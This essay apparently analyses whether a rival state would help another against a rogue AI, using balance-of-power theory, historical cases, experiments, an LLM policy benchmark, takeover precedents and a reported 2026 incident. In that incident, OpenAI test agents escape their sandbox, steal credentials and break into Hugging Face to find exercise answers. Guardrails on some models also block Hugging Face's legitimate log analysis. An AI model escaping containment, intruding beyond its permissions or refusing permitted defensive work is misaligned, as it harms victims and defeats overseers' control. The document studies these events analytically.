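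In *History vs. Neo-realism*, Elman, Elman and Schroeder (1995) debated what such behaviour means for realism. Colin Elman and Miriam Fendius Elman, who took the realist side, accepted that Schroeder's evidence was a problem for Waltz because it suggested that states rarely balance. But they argued that hiding and bandwagoning were sensible responses to danger by states that cared about their survival, as realists assume states do. For example, several countries moved towards Germany as it grew stronger before the Second World War, then changed sides as the war turned against it. The Elmans added that Waltz himself expected failures to balance when there were many great powers. In a brief rejoinder, Schroeder strongly rejected the claim that his account supported their theory.

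Fiammenghi objects that if one version of realism predicts balancing and another predicts long periods of domination, no historical outcome can prove realism wrong. The Elmans' defence also makes it harder to predict what B will do, because if helping A, hiding and joining the rogue can all be sensible, knowing that B is sensible does not tell us which it will choose.

Fiammenghi tries to recover a prediction by linking other states' response to the rising state's power. At first, growing stronger makes that state safer by attracting allies and deterring rivals. As it grows further, its allies desert it and its opponents mobilise. If it becomes too strong for any coalition to beat, the others give up and join it. If a rogue AI followed this pattern, it would meet a united response only in the middle stage. The length of that stage would depend on how fast the AI grew. Prussia missed its chance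 by days, even though its enemy moved on foot and horseback.

### The Soviet Union as bystander, 1939 to 1941

Most of these studies examine coalitions against states that were already strong. B's problem is narrower, because the attacker has struck B's rival and may or may not strike B next. Two well-known cases are similar, but people remember them partly because the bystander suffered for its choice. Standing aside has often been much safer. When Prussia and its German allies defeated France in 1870–71, Russia used the opportunity to renounce treaty limits on its Black Sea navy, and it did not have to fight Germany until 1914. Choosing only that war as evidence could make exploiting a rival's weakness seem much wiser than it usually is.

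In the summer of 1939, the Soviet Union was negotiating with Britain and France and also with Germany. The talks with Britain and France stalled, partly because Poland would not allow Soviet troops to cross its territory. On 23 August, the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression pact with Germany, and a secret protocol divided much of eastern Europe between them. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September, Britain and France declared war two days later, and the Soviet army began occupying eastern Poland on 17 September.

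On 7 September, Stalin told Georgi Dimitrov, the head of the Communist International, that he saw nothing wrong with the two groups of capitalist countries fighting hard and weakening each other, and that Soviet policy could set one against the other. Dimitrov recorded this in his diary, and the entry is unusually clear evidence of a leader's relative-gains reasoning and wish to practise bloodletting.

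The Soviet Union also helped the attacker. Over the next 22 months, it sent Germany about 900,000 tons of oil, well over a million tons of grain, and metal ores that the British blockade would otherwise have kept out. Germany paid with machine tools, weapons and an unfinished cruiser.

Stalin's policy depended on a long war in the west, but France signed an armistice on 22 June 1940, six weeks after the German attack. Nikita Khrushchev later recalled Stalin cursing the British and French for not putting up more resistance. Stalin then annexed the Baltic states, took territory from Romania, and in November offered terms for joining the alliance of Germany, Italy and Japan. One might expect a government that had merely been passing the buck to step in against Germany once Britain and France were losing.

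A frightened government could have behaved as Stalin's did after France fell, so his conduct does not prove that he still welcomed his rivals' losses. The Soviet army had performed badly against Finland the previous winter, and no other great power on the Continent was still fighting Germany. Walt's exception for states without available allies might therefore explain Stalin's conduct in that period, but not his pact with Germany in August 1939, when Britain and France were still negotiating with him.

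In April 1941, Winston Churchill tried to warn Stalin by sending him intelligence about German troop movements in eastern Europe. Stalin suspected a British plot to draw him into the war. His suspicion had some basis, since Britain badly wanted him to fight Germany. B might dismiss a sincere warning from A for the same reason.

Germany invaded the Soviet Union on 22 June 1941, using many captured French vehicles. Churchill promised the Soviets help in a broadcast that evening. On 12 July, Britain and the Soviet Union agreed to support each other and not to make a separate peace, although little more than a year earlier Britain and France had been planning to bomb the Soviet oilfields at Baku.

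The speed of this change fits Walt's theory well. But by July 1941 Germany was attacking both countries, so neither was a bystander. The case supports the claim that rivals unite once the same enemy has attacked both of them, but it gives no reason to expect B to join A before the enemy attacks B too.

The United States was closer to B's position, because Germany had not yet attacked it. In June 1941, Truman proposed helping whichever side was losing, so that Germany and the Soviet Union would kill as many of each other's soldiers as possible. People who quote him often leave out the end, where he said that he did not want to see Hitler victorious under any circumstances. He considered Germany the worse of the two, even though he wanted both to suffer losses.

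President Roosevelt promised aid to the Soviet Union within days of the invasion, and the United States eventually sent about $11 billion in supplies. This is the best evidence in the case for Walt's theory, since the United States had not yet been attacked when it began helping a government it distrusted against one it feared more. However, the Soviet Union was not yet America's main rival, and American leaders had less reason to worry about its recovery than B would have to worry about A's.

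Hitler also depended on Stalin, who could have stopped the trains carrying oil and grain. A rogue AI with enough stolen machines and money might need nothing from B. In that case, B could not weaken it by withholding supplies, though the rogue would also have less reason to offer B a deal.

### Tlaxcala, the Tarascans and the fall of the Aztecs

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers. Tlaxcala, a small state long at war with the Aztecs, fought him for several weeks in September, then made peace and became his most important ally. Cortés had attacked the bystander before its rival, so Tlaxcala did not start in the same position as B.

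Tlaxcala's choice in 1520 is a closer match. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of their capital, Tenochtitlan, that summer, and he retreated to Tlaxcala with the remains of his army. Aztec envoys followed with gifts that included salt, which their blockade had long kept from the Tlaxcalans, and proposed an alliance against the Spaniards. One of Tlaxcala's commanders, Xicotencatl the Younger, wanted to accept. The other leaders overruled him, and Tlaxcala helped Cortés destroy Tenochtitlan in 1521.

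Both theories can explain the refusal. The Tlaxcalans knew what the Aztecs had done to them for decades and knew little about what Spain would do, so on Walt's theory they may have ranked the Aztecs as the greater threat. They also stood to gain from their rival's fall. Kaufman and colleagues describe a similar trap, in which a state joins a distant power against a weaker but nearer one and then finds that it has helped remove the strongest obstacle in the distant power's path. Tlaxcala kept its local government and won some privileges, but became subject to the Spanish crown.

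The Tarascan empire, to the west, was more like B. It was a large state that had defeated an Aztec invasion about forty years earlier, and Cortés had not attacked it. According to the *Relación de Michoacán*, which a Spanish friar compiled from Tarascan accounts around 1540, the Aztecs sent envoys to ask for help. The Tarascan ruler decided not to give it, partly because he feared that the Aztecs would betray his men to the newcomers. He soon died of smallpox, and his successor had a later group of envoys killed. The Tarascans submitted to Spain in 1522 without a major battle, and a Spanish official executed their ruler in 1530. The friar wrote under Spanish rule, so his account of the ruler's motives may not be reliable. If it is reliable, the Tarascans held back more because they distrusted the Aztecs than because they welcomed their losses.

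Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, discussed the conquest in a 2020 essay, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover*, arguing that a small force can sometimes conquer a large region quickly even if its technology and strategic skill are only somewhat better than its opponents'. Cortés and Francisco Pizarro, who conquered the Incas, benefited from local divisions. On this view, an AI would not need to be stronger than all of humanity, because it could recruit some people to fight others.

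One objection is that smallpox explains much of the Spanish victory in Mexico. It killed the Aztec ruler Cuitláhuac in 1520, along with a large part of the population, and a rogue AI might have nothing comparable. Kokotajlo's third case partly answers this, since Afonso de Albuquerque seized important ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal without a similar advantage from disease. But controlling ports and sea routes is a much smaller achievement than ruling Mexico.

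The historian Matthew Restall argued in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that the usual story exaggerates what a handful of Spaniards did and neglects their local allies, who vastly outnumbered them. His argument weakens the comparison with a rogue AI in one way, because the conquest was partly a war among Mesoamericans that the Spaniards joined, but it also makes the allies' choice more important. The Tlaxcalans could probably have finished Cortés off when he returned in 1520 with a beaten army. B might have a similar chance to finish off the rogue if A drove it from most of its machines.

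Kokotajlo also chose three famous successes. Other expeditions failed. In 1517, Maya warriors in Yucatán drove off Francisco Hernández de Córdoba, who died of his wounds. In 1528, about 300 men marched inland with Pánfilo de Narváez in Florida, and only four survived. A fair estimate of how often small forces succeed would have to include failed expeditions like these. It would also have to account for the differences between a machine and Cortés, who could not copy himself but could receive horses, gunpowder and fresh troops from an empire overseas.

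### Threats to everyone

B might behave differently if it believed that the rogue endangered all of humanity. But Nathan Sears found that great powers have often failed to treat such dangers as threats to humanity, which he called macrosecuritization failure. Macrosecuritizing a danger means presenting it as a threat to the survival of a group larger than a nation, and persuading governments to take exceptional measures against it. Sears argued that great powers tend instead to see the danger as a matter of national security, and then worry about what their rivals will do with it.

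One of his cases is the attempt to bring atomic energy under international control after the Second World War. In June 1946, the United States proposed an international authority with powers of inspection, but would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the weapons first. The American plan required the Soviet Union to stop its bomb project while the United States still had bombs, and under the Soviet plan the United States would have given up its advantage before it could check what the Soviet Union was doing. Both governments said that atomic war threatened civilisation, but they failed to agree, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949.

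Rivals have cooperated better against some shared dangers. The Soviet Union proposed a worldwide campaign against smallpox in 1958 and donated over a billion doses of vaccine, the United States contributed money and experts, and the disease was gone by 1980. Both countries had already eliminated smallpox at home, so they were protecting themselves against its return, and neither could use vaccinations in countries such as India against the other. If B helped A against a rogue AI, B could not be as sure that A wouldn't use that help against it.

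## Experiments on shared threats and rival losses

Historians can rarely tell whether a leader stayed out of a war from fear or because he was pleased to see a rival suffer. Experimenters can separate these motives by changing one thing at a time. Their subjects are mostly students and survey respondents, and more recently language models, so applying the results to B's cabinet requires some care.

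### Paying to harm a rival

*"In-group love" and "out-group hate" as motives for individual participation* (Halevy, Bornstein and Sagiv, 2008) uses a game to test whether people who make sacrifices in a conflict want to help their own side or hurt the other. Two groups of three play for money. Each player starts with ten tokens and can keep each one for 2 units of money or put it in one of two pools. A token in the harmless pool gives 1 unit to each member of the player's group, including the player. A token in the harmful pool does the same but also takes 1 unit from each member of the other group.

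A selfish player keeps every token, because a token is worth 2 units if kept and returns only 1 to its owner if contributed. A player who cares about the group contributes, because each contributed token gives the group's three members a total of 3 units. Both pools have the same effect on the player and the group, so the only reason to choose the harmful pool is to make the other group worse off. Under Grieco's formula, anyone who contributes should choose the harmful pool if k, the weight on the gap between the two sides, is even slightly above zero.

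Players contributed almost exclusively to the harmless pool. When Halevy and colleagues let group members talk to one another before playing, they became more generous to their own group but no more aggressive towards the other. An older version of the game has only the harmful pool, so players who seem hostile may just be trying to help their own side.

Groups created for an experiment have little reason to dislike each other, so Weisel and Böhm (2015), in *"Ingroup love" and "outgroup hate" in intergroup conflict between natural groups*, studied real rivals: football fans and supporters of political parties. Players were still generally reluctant to harm the other side, except when the division between the groups was a moral one. In another version, players could help their own group alone or help both groups. Here, greater enmity did make players more likely to help only their own.

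B's choice is closer to this last version. A government that would never sabotage A's power stations might still keep its engineers at home. Together, the two games suggest that rivalry is more likely to make B stand aside than exploit A's weakness.

### Trade deals that cost the other country more

In *The Impact of In-group Favoritism on Trade Preferences*, Mutz and Kim (2017) studied a similar question in a national sample of 2,350 Americans. In December 2013, they described a trade policy to each respondent in one of three ways: the United States gained jobs and its partner lost them, the United States lost jobs and its partner gained them, or both gained jobs.

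Relative-gains theory predicts different levels of support for the two versions in which Americans gained jobs. If each country gains 1, Grieco's formula values the policy at 1 for the United States. If the partner loses 1 instead, the value is 1 + 2k, so at k = 0.5 the policy is worth twice as much. But average support was almost identical, at 2.78 and 2.74 on a four-point scale. Respondents cared a lot about American jobs, since 78% opposed a policy that would eliminate one American job and create 1,000 abroad, but on average they cared very little about whether the partner gained or lost.

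Respondents differed in ways the average doesn't show. In a survey two to three months earlier, Mutz and Kim had asked them whether trade creates jobs in one country at the expense of the other, and how much they valued hierarchy between groups. Those who believed that one country gains jobs at the other's expense, or who strongly valued hierarchy, preferred the policy that hurt the trading partner. B's k may therefore depend partly on who is in office when the rogue AI attacks.

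In *Relative Gains in the Shadow of a Trade War*, Yeung and Quek (2022) suspected that two motives had cancelled out in Mutz and Kim's full sample. News that a policy hurts foreigners might please people who want to get ahead but trouble people who dislike causing harm. Yeung and Quek surveyed 1,733 Americans online in August 2018, during the US-China trade war. Some respondents read about removing import limits, which would benefit both countries. Others read about imposing limits, which would help Americans and hurt the trading partner. Some in each group also learned that the partner would gain or lose more than the United States gained.

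| Policy | Extra information | Support without it (0–6) | Support with it (0–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove limits | China gains more | 4.40 | 3.69 |
| Remove limits | Unnamed country gains more | 4.89 | 4.59 |
| Impose limits | China's loss exceeds the American gain | 3.39 | 2.82 |
| Impose limits | Unnamed country's loss exceeds the American gain | 3.38 | 2.58 |

Respondents disliked a deal that helped China more than it helped them, as Grieco would expect. The effect was weaker for the unnamed country and could be due to chance. But support for import limits fell when China's losses were larger, even in the middle of a trade war. Grieco's formula predicts that larger Chinese losses would make the limits more attractive. The one-sided version, which counts only a rival's lead, does somewhat better, but it cannot explain why support fell.

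Yeung and Quek's explanation is that people don't like to hurt others. That reluctance may do little to help A, because respondents who backed the import limits would have been supporting a policy that caused the harm, whereas B's voters would not have caused the rogue's attack. Yeung and Quek argue that refusing a deal that benefits both sides does not raise the same concern, because it leaves foreigners no worse off than before. B's voters might see a refusal to send engineers in the same way, and they might also resent a rescue that did much more for A than for B.

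### Sherif's summer camps

The social psychologist Muzafer Sherif ran the best-known experiments on whether a shared problem can reconcile enemies. In 1954, he and his colleagues took 22 boys, most of them eleven years old, to a camp at Robbers Cave in Oklahoma and divided them into two groups, the Rattlers and the Eagles. A tournament with prizes soon led the boys to burn each other's flags and raid each other's cabins. Bringing the groups together for meals and films only gave them new chances to fight.

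The staff then set problems that neither group could easily solve alone. The camp's water supply failed, for example, and a truck meant to fetch food would not start until all the boys pulled it with a rope. After several days, the share of the Rattlers' friendship choices that went to Eagles had risen from about 6% to 36%, and the share of the Eagles' choices that went to Rattlers had risen from about 8% to 23%.

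At a camp in 1949, Sherif gave two groups of boys a common enemy by having them play together against an outside softball team. This reduced hostility for a while, but he thought that uniting two groups against a third risked creating a larger conflict, and he did not use the method later at Robbers Cave.

The water failure affected both groups, so it resembles Reagan's universal threat more than an attack on A alone. Sherif did not test whether the Rattlers would repair the Eagles' water pipe while their own was working.

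Later critics doubted that the boys had behaved as freely as Sherif implied. In *The Lost Boys* (2018), the psychologist Gina Perry describes a failed 1953 camp where the boys had made friends before the staff separated them. The staff secretly damaged the boys' belongings to provoke a feud, but the boys stayed on good terms and began to suspect the adults. The psychologist Michael Billig had argued in 1976 that the staff were a third group with power over the other two. The adults at Robbers Cave could cancel the tournament and choose the next task, but under anarchy no one has that power over A and B.

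### When nobody knows the danger point

Collective-risk games come closer to testing whether danger alone produces cooperation. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008) gave 180 students €40 each and put them in groups of six. In each of ten rounds, a player could pay €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. Players kept their remaining money if the account reached €120, and otherwise faced a known chance of losing all of it.

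A player who paid a fair share of €20 in a group that succeeded kept €20. The table compares this with the average amount kept by a player who paid nothing in a group that failed.

| Chance of losing the money | Average kept after paying nothing | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €36 | 0 of 10 |

At a 90% risk, half the groups failed, although every player in them would have been far better off if all six had paid their share. The high risk made cooperation more common but did not guarantee it, even among students with no history of rivalry.

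Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) tested how uncertainty affects cooperation against a shared threat. In their experiment, 400 students in groups of ten contributed chips to prevent a catastrophe that would cost each of them €15. Some groups knew that they needed 150 chips. Others knew only that the requirement was between 100 and 200, with every number equally likely. Most groups that knew the requirement met it, but cooperation collapsed in the groups that didn't know it, even though players could propose targets and make pledges beforehand. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made much less difference.

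The incentives explain why. If a group needs exactly 150 chips and has 149, one more chip saves each player €15. If the requirement could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to the player who gives it. Each contributed chip also paid every player €0.05, for a total of €0.20. Players had ten cheap chips that cost €0.10 each and ten expensive ones that cost €1. Selfish players would therefore give only their cheap chips, leaving the group with 100 chips and an almost certain catastrophe, even though each expensive chip would have been worth €2 to the ten players combined.

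B would face a similar problem if it knew that the rogue AI would become unbeatable at some point but not when. If A and B both knew that the rogue could no longer be stopped once it captured a particular data centre, B would know the last moment at which its help could matter. But if B's analysts could say only that the point was between two weeks and six months away, each extra day of waiting would seem to add very little risk. In a 2014 follow-up, Barrett and Dannenberg found that cooperation could survive if the range was narrow enough. Better estimates of how fast the rogue was growing might therefore do more to persuade B to help than further warnings about how terrible it was.

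These games leave out much of B's situation. All players face the same loss at the same time, and nobody has to worry about what a rescued player will do next. The games also have no attacker that chooses its victims, and the common-enemy effect in De Jaegher and Hoyer's model depends on one.

### What language models recommend

B's officials might also ask a language model what to do. American agencies have been exploring the use of such models to help with planning and decisions, and the US Air Force has let its personnel experiment with one system, NIPRGPT. A model that favoured one strategy could influence which options reached ministers, especially if the government had only hours to decide.

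Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark*, tested seven models on 400 invented scenarios, 100 of them about alliances. In each alliance scenario, the model had to choose between balancing and one alternative: bandwagoning (36 scenarios), seeking more power (33) or buck-passing (31). All seven models chose balancing more than 70% of the time. Seeking more power, the option closest to exploiting A's weakness, was the least popular. Qwen2 72B, a Chinese model, chose it most often, in 6.67% of all alliance scenarios, or roughly a fifth of those that offered it.

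This is weak evidence that a model would tell B to help A. Balancing was always one of two options, so a model choosing at random would have balanced half the time. Jensen and colleagues also count a state building up its own strength as balancing, so a model could score well by telling B to secure its own networks and ignore A. Their scenarios involved states, not rogue AI systems.

The number of options can matter too. In scenarios about the use of force, Gemini 1.5 Pro chose force more than 40% of the time when the only alternative was not to use it. When Jensen and colleagues added the option of threatening force, the model mostly chose to threaten. If B's staff offered a model only a full rescue or nothing, they might not learn that it would have chosen a half-measure, such as sending A a warning but no engineers.

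The models were also generally less likely to recommend force to China and Russia than to the United States and Britain. If advice about a rogue AI varied in the same way, the United States and China could get different answers from the same model about the same attack.

All of these results are old by the standards of AI. Jensen and colleagues tested the commercial models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in December 2024, and developers have since released several generations of successors. The researchers kept most of the scenarios private so that they could test newer models on them. Until someone runs those tests, officials have little basis for assuming that a current model would balance as often as the older ones did. They would have more reason for caution if the rogue AI had started as a copy of the model they were consulting.

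### RAND's rogue AI exercise

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which people did face a rogue AI. RAND ran its "Robot Insurgency" scenario four times in 2025, with about 50 players in total, a third of them current or former US officials. They played the president's senior security advisers after a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. At first, nobody knew who was responsible. Players who suspected China considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move in the Taiwan Strait. They thought an attack by a rogue AI would require rapid cooperation with China, and that it would be very hard to do both. A week later in the scenario, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible. All four groups then said that cooperation with other countries, including China, was vital, and players suggested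 setting up a back channel to Beijing in advance. But players also wanted ways to deter China and other states from taking advantage of the crisis.

The players were in A's position and nobody played China, so the exercise shows what A might hope for and fear from B. The scenario also included similar attacks around the world, which gave China a reason to cooperate that B would lack if the rogue attacked only A. Rich Girven of RAND, describing 52 runs of its AI crisis scenarios, says their goal is "not prediction but preparedness".

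### From volunteers to governments

Political leaders may respond to experiments more like ordinary people than one would expect. In a 2022 article, Joshua Kertzer, a political scientist at Harvard, compared experiments on elites with matching experiments on the public and found that the two groups usually reacted in similar ways. Public opinion can also matter directly, because an elected government in B would have to justify to its voters the sacrifices made to rescue a rival.

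The players in Halevy and colleagues' game decided alone, but governments decide in groups. Tim Wildschut and colleagues reviewed many experiments in 2003 and found that groups generally behave more competitively towards each other than individuals do. Group members tend to expect the worst of another group, and they can justify selfish choices to one another as loyalty. Governments may therefore be less reluctant to harm a rival than the players in these games were.

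Ministers also risk other people's lives and money. A student who gives up €20 is being generous, but a minister might think it irresponsible to be generous with the nation's security. Language models are an even poorer guide, because a model loses nothing if its advice is wrong.

A closer test would put two rival teams in a game where an attacker strikes one of them first and the other can pay to help. The experimenter could vary the chance that the attacker strikes the second team next, and whether a rescued team could later take money from its rescuer. The experimenter would then check whether the second team still holds back when a rescued rival could do it no harm. Grieco's formula gives it a reason to hold back in that case, but Walt's theory does not.

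## How rivals behaved when AI agents attacked outsiders in 2026

In 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long computer tasks by themselves, broke into outside organisations without being told to. These incidents were real, though tiny compared with the attack on A. Each one hit somebody first while competitors and foreign governments watched, so they give some evidence of who warns, who helps and who profits.

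The July attack on Hugging Face is the best documented. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. The agents escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face because they expected to find the answers there. Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports findings by the research organisation METR that about 700 agents attacked the company and about 1,200 exchanged messages on a board they had set up without permission.

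Experts disagree about whether these agents went rogue. Scientific American quotes one, Alan Woodward, as saying that this was not really running amok. The agents showed little sign of wanting to do damage. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) quotes a Hugging Face employee who noticed that whenever the agents sent a destructive command to a cloud service, they only simulated it. But a rogue AI need not be malicious, and for ten days these agents pursued their goal by forbidden means without OpenAI's knowledge. A more important difference from the attack on A is that OpenAI could stop the tests once it noticed what was happening.

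### Who was hit, and who knew

The dates come from Forlini's timeline and OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in July | What happened |
|---|---|
| 4–8 | Heavy activity by the agents brings down a service inside OpenAI, which rebuilds it and resumes testing. |
| 9 | The agents begin the attack from an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. |
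| 10 | An agent finds Hugging Face users' credentials on the open internet and shares them with the others. |
| 11–12 | The agents get into Hugging Face's servers and collect more credentials. |
| 13 | The attack on Hugging Face ends, and the agents turn back to OpenAI's own networks. |
| 16 | Hugging Face announces that an AI system broke in, but does not know whose. |
| 19 | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it begins stopping the tests. |
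| 20 | OpenAI connects the agents to the attack on Hugging Face. |
| 21 | OpenAI publicly admits responsibility. |

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, but the company found no tampering with its public models. A week after its first admission, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used four accounts on other online services. The agents also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. To a Chinese official, then, this was an accident in which an American company's agents attacked both that company and another American company.

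In late May, one OpenAI team had noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. The leaders who dealt with the July outage did not know how significant this was. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. A government in A's position could make the same mistake, with one office holding the crucial evidence while another assures B that all is well.

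OpenAI learned almost by chance that it was responsible. According to Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials its investigation had found, and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them. By then, eleven days had passed since the attack began, even though both companies were in the same country and had good reasons to talk. B would probably have to wait longer for a reliable account from A, perhaps too long if the rogue was copying itself quickly.

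### Why using a Chinese model was not help from China

Hugging Face needed to work out what the agents had done from a log of more than 17,000 of their actions. It first tried American models that run on their developers' servers, but the models' guardrails against dangerous requests blocked the work because the log contained real attack commands. Forlini identifies these models as Opus and Fable, made by OpenAI's competitor Anthropic. Hugging Face then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai that it could run on its own machines, and finished the analysis in hours rather than the usual days.

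Hugging Face's choice of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, attracted more attention than the attack itself, according to Fortune's *Hugging Face turns to Chinese open source AI* (2026), and some headlines exaggerated what the model had done. ChinaTalk, a newsletter about China and technology, concludes that Hugging Face used it mostly to investigate the attack afterwards. Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face told CNBC that the model had helped the company contain the attack very quickly. But Dwarkesh Patel, who read the later reports closely, had seen no evidence that open models provided significant defence during the attack. The two accounts are easier to reconcile if containment includes working out which stolen credentials to cancel.

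Even if GLM-5.2 had stopped the attack by itself, that would not have been Chinese aid to Hugging Face. Z.ai had published the model in June for anyone to use. Hugging Face did not need permission from Z.ai or the Chinese government, and none of the attack data left its machines. A rival deciding whether to help has to give something up and can refuse, but nobody in China faced that decision in July. The attackers could have used the same model, and when Hugging Face first disclosed the attack, it thought an open-weight model might be behind it.

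China could choose whether its companies keep publishing new models. If they stopped, American defenders would still have GLM-5.2 but would not get its successors. Beijing could also allow or forbid Z.ai's engineers to help the United States adapt a model for use against a particular rogue AI. Either decision would be much better evidence of how China treats a rival in trouble than American access to GLM-5.2 is.

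Sherman (2026) argues in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* that if the United States had banned Chinese models, Hugging Face would have had only the American ones that refused to do the work. He accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors and that they undercut American companies, but argues that a government which treats every Chinese model as a loss for its own side may weaken its own defences. Relative-gains reasoning could therefore lead a state to harm itself, whatever its rival decides.

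Chinese companies may still have profited. Soni and Singh, writing for Reuters the day after OpenAI's admission, reported fears that American guardrails would drive customers to Chinese competitors. Yang (2026) reports in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* that Chinese models went from a small minority to a majority of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, between February and September. Yang does not attribute the rise to the attack, and Chinese models are often cheaper, which might explain much of it. Z.ai certainly got a lot of free publicity. But China received this gain without doing anything to prolong the attack, so it is weak evidence of whether China would stand aside to obtain one.

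### What competing laboratories did

American AI companies are rivals too, and some of them could have gained from OpenAI's embarrassment. Anthropic's models failed to help Hugging Face because their guardrails blocked the material it submitted, but there is no sign that Anthropic wanted this. The guardrails would presumably have blocked the same material from any customer. Hugging Face said it was not arguing against safety measures, and it reported its experience to the companies concerned.

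OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives trusted defenders access to its cybersecurity models. This looks more like making amends than helping a competitor, because OpenAI had caused the attack and Hugging Face had already stopped it. OpenAI also told the software company JFrog about a previously unknown flaw that the agents had used to reach the internet, and JFrog fixed it. The fix protects everyone who uses JFrog's software, including OpenAI's rivals, but OpenAI had little reason to keep the flaw secret because it used the software too.

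Other companies pressed OpenAI to explain itself. *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (Forlini, 2026) reports that John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder and now chief scientist at a competitor, Thinking Machines, asked for a detailed transcript. He wanted to know, among other things, whether the agent in charge had known about the hacking or whether its subordinates had drifted from its goals. Michele Catasta, president of the software company Replit, said the whole industry needed to prepare for more such incidents. Both men had a defensive reason to want the information, because their own companies' agents might behave the same way. But more disclosure would also have embarrassed a competitor, so their conduct fits both balance-of-threat and relative-gains theory.

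OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and the research organisations METR and Redwood Research published their own analysis the same day. OpenAI had asked them to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period excludes the signs that OpenAI missed in May and most of the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own networks. B might face the same problem if A invited B's experts to investigate but chose which days they could examine.

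The rivals came closest to an alliance in September. On the 12th, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay proposing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among the leading developers, and more international cooperation. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, who runs another competitor, backed his call for caution, according to NDTV Profit's *China Differs On Anthropic CEO's AI Slowdown Call*. Walt would expect roughly this from rivals who have begun to fear something more than they fear each other.

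This support is weak evidence, however, because a company gives up little by endorsing something publicly. Amodei also wanted to keep American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China, which would make it harder for Chinese companies to catch up while American ones held back. The American companies were therefore considering restraint on terms that might protect their lead. Unlike A and B, they also have a government above them that could enforce an agreement.

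### A late warning to an ally

AI agents also breached an Australian government portal in 2026. OpenAI knew about the breach for weeks before Australia learned of it. By contrast, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face within about a day of linking its agents to the July attack.

Australia is an American ally, so under relative-gains theory the United States has little reason to withhold information from it. The delay also began with a company, which may worry about lawsuits, customers and its reputation before it thinks about the balance of power. It may also need time to find out what its agents did. Whatever the reason for the delay, the government that owned the portal could not look for further damage or warn other departments until it knew. If the rogue AI had come from a company in B, B's government might also learn about it late, and A might think the silence was deliberate.

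### How China reacted

Chinese reactions are the closest evidence of how B might see an attack on A, but they show less about what B would do. No state was in danger in July, and Hugging Face dealt with the attack itself, so Chinese leaders did not have to decide whether to help. Walt would not expect an alliance against so small a threat, so the lack of one does not count against his theory.

Much of the Chinese coverage presented the attack as an American failure. ChinaTalk found that state-led accounts on the social network Weibo promoted hashtags about OpenAI losing control of its model and Hugging Face seeking help from a Chinese one. Xinhua, the state news agency, wrote that Z.ai's model had "saved the day". The state magazine Beijing Review claimed in *Who's watching the machines?* (2026) that Chinese technology had "neutralized" the incident. That was an overstatement, because Hugging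 Face's own staff and systems had stopped the intrusion.

This coverage fits relative-gains theory because it treats an American accident as a success for China. The gain was in reputation, especially among foreign customers choosing between American and Chinese models. But the same Beijing Review article called international collaboration necessary and complained that rivalry between states prevents them from sharing security information. ChinaTalk also warns against assuming that Beijing ordered the boasts, because Chinese media know that nationalism attracts an audience.

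Science and Technology Daily, the newspaper of China's science ministry, was much more sober. On 29 August, it reported that no human had directly instructed the agents to attack and asked how to detect such behaviour in time. It separately interviewed Huang Wenhong, a researcher at an institute affiliated with the industry ministry, who recommended using AI to fight AI and treating every agent as a potential insider threat. Zhou Hongyi, a co-founder of the Chinese security company Qihoo 360, wrote in July that an agent doesn't need to be brilliant at every step because it never gets tired. He wanted strict limits on what agents can reach and how long they can run.

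In Walt's theory, a state must recognise a danger before it can unite with others against it. These writers had recognised one, but their remedies were mostly defences that China could build alone. Zhou was also preparing against the United States. The Decoder's *Chinese cybersecurity firm builds AI tools to rival Mythos* quotes him describing a contest in which "the enemy is fast and we are slow", a reference to Mythos, an Anthropic model with strong hacking abilities. Building a Chinese equivalent is internal balancing against American AI.

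Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, focused on the same threat in an article published on 13 September. He named Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber as signs of a "disruptive upgrade" in the ability to find and exploit software flaws, but did not allege that anyone had used either model against China (Martin, 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). The first danger he listed was that hostile forces could threaten China's political security by spreading rumours made with AI. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) describes him as viewing AI mainly in terms of political control, foreign threats and strategic rivalry.

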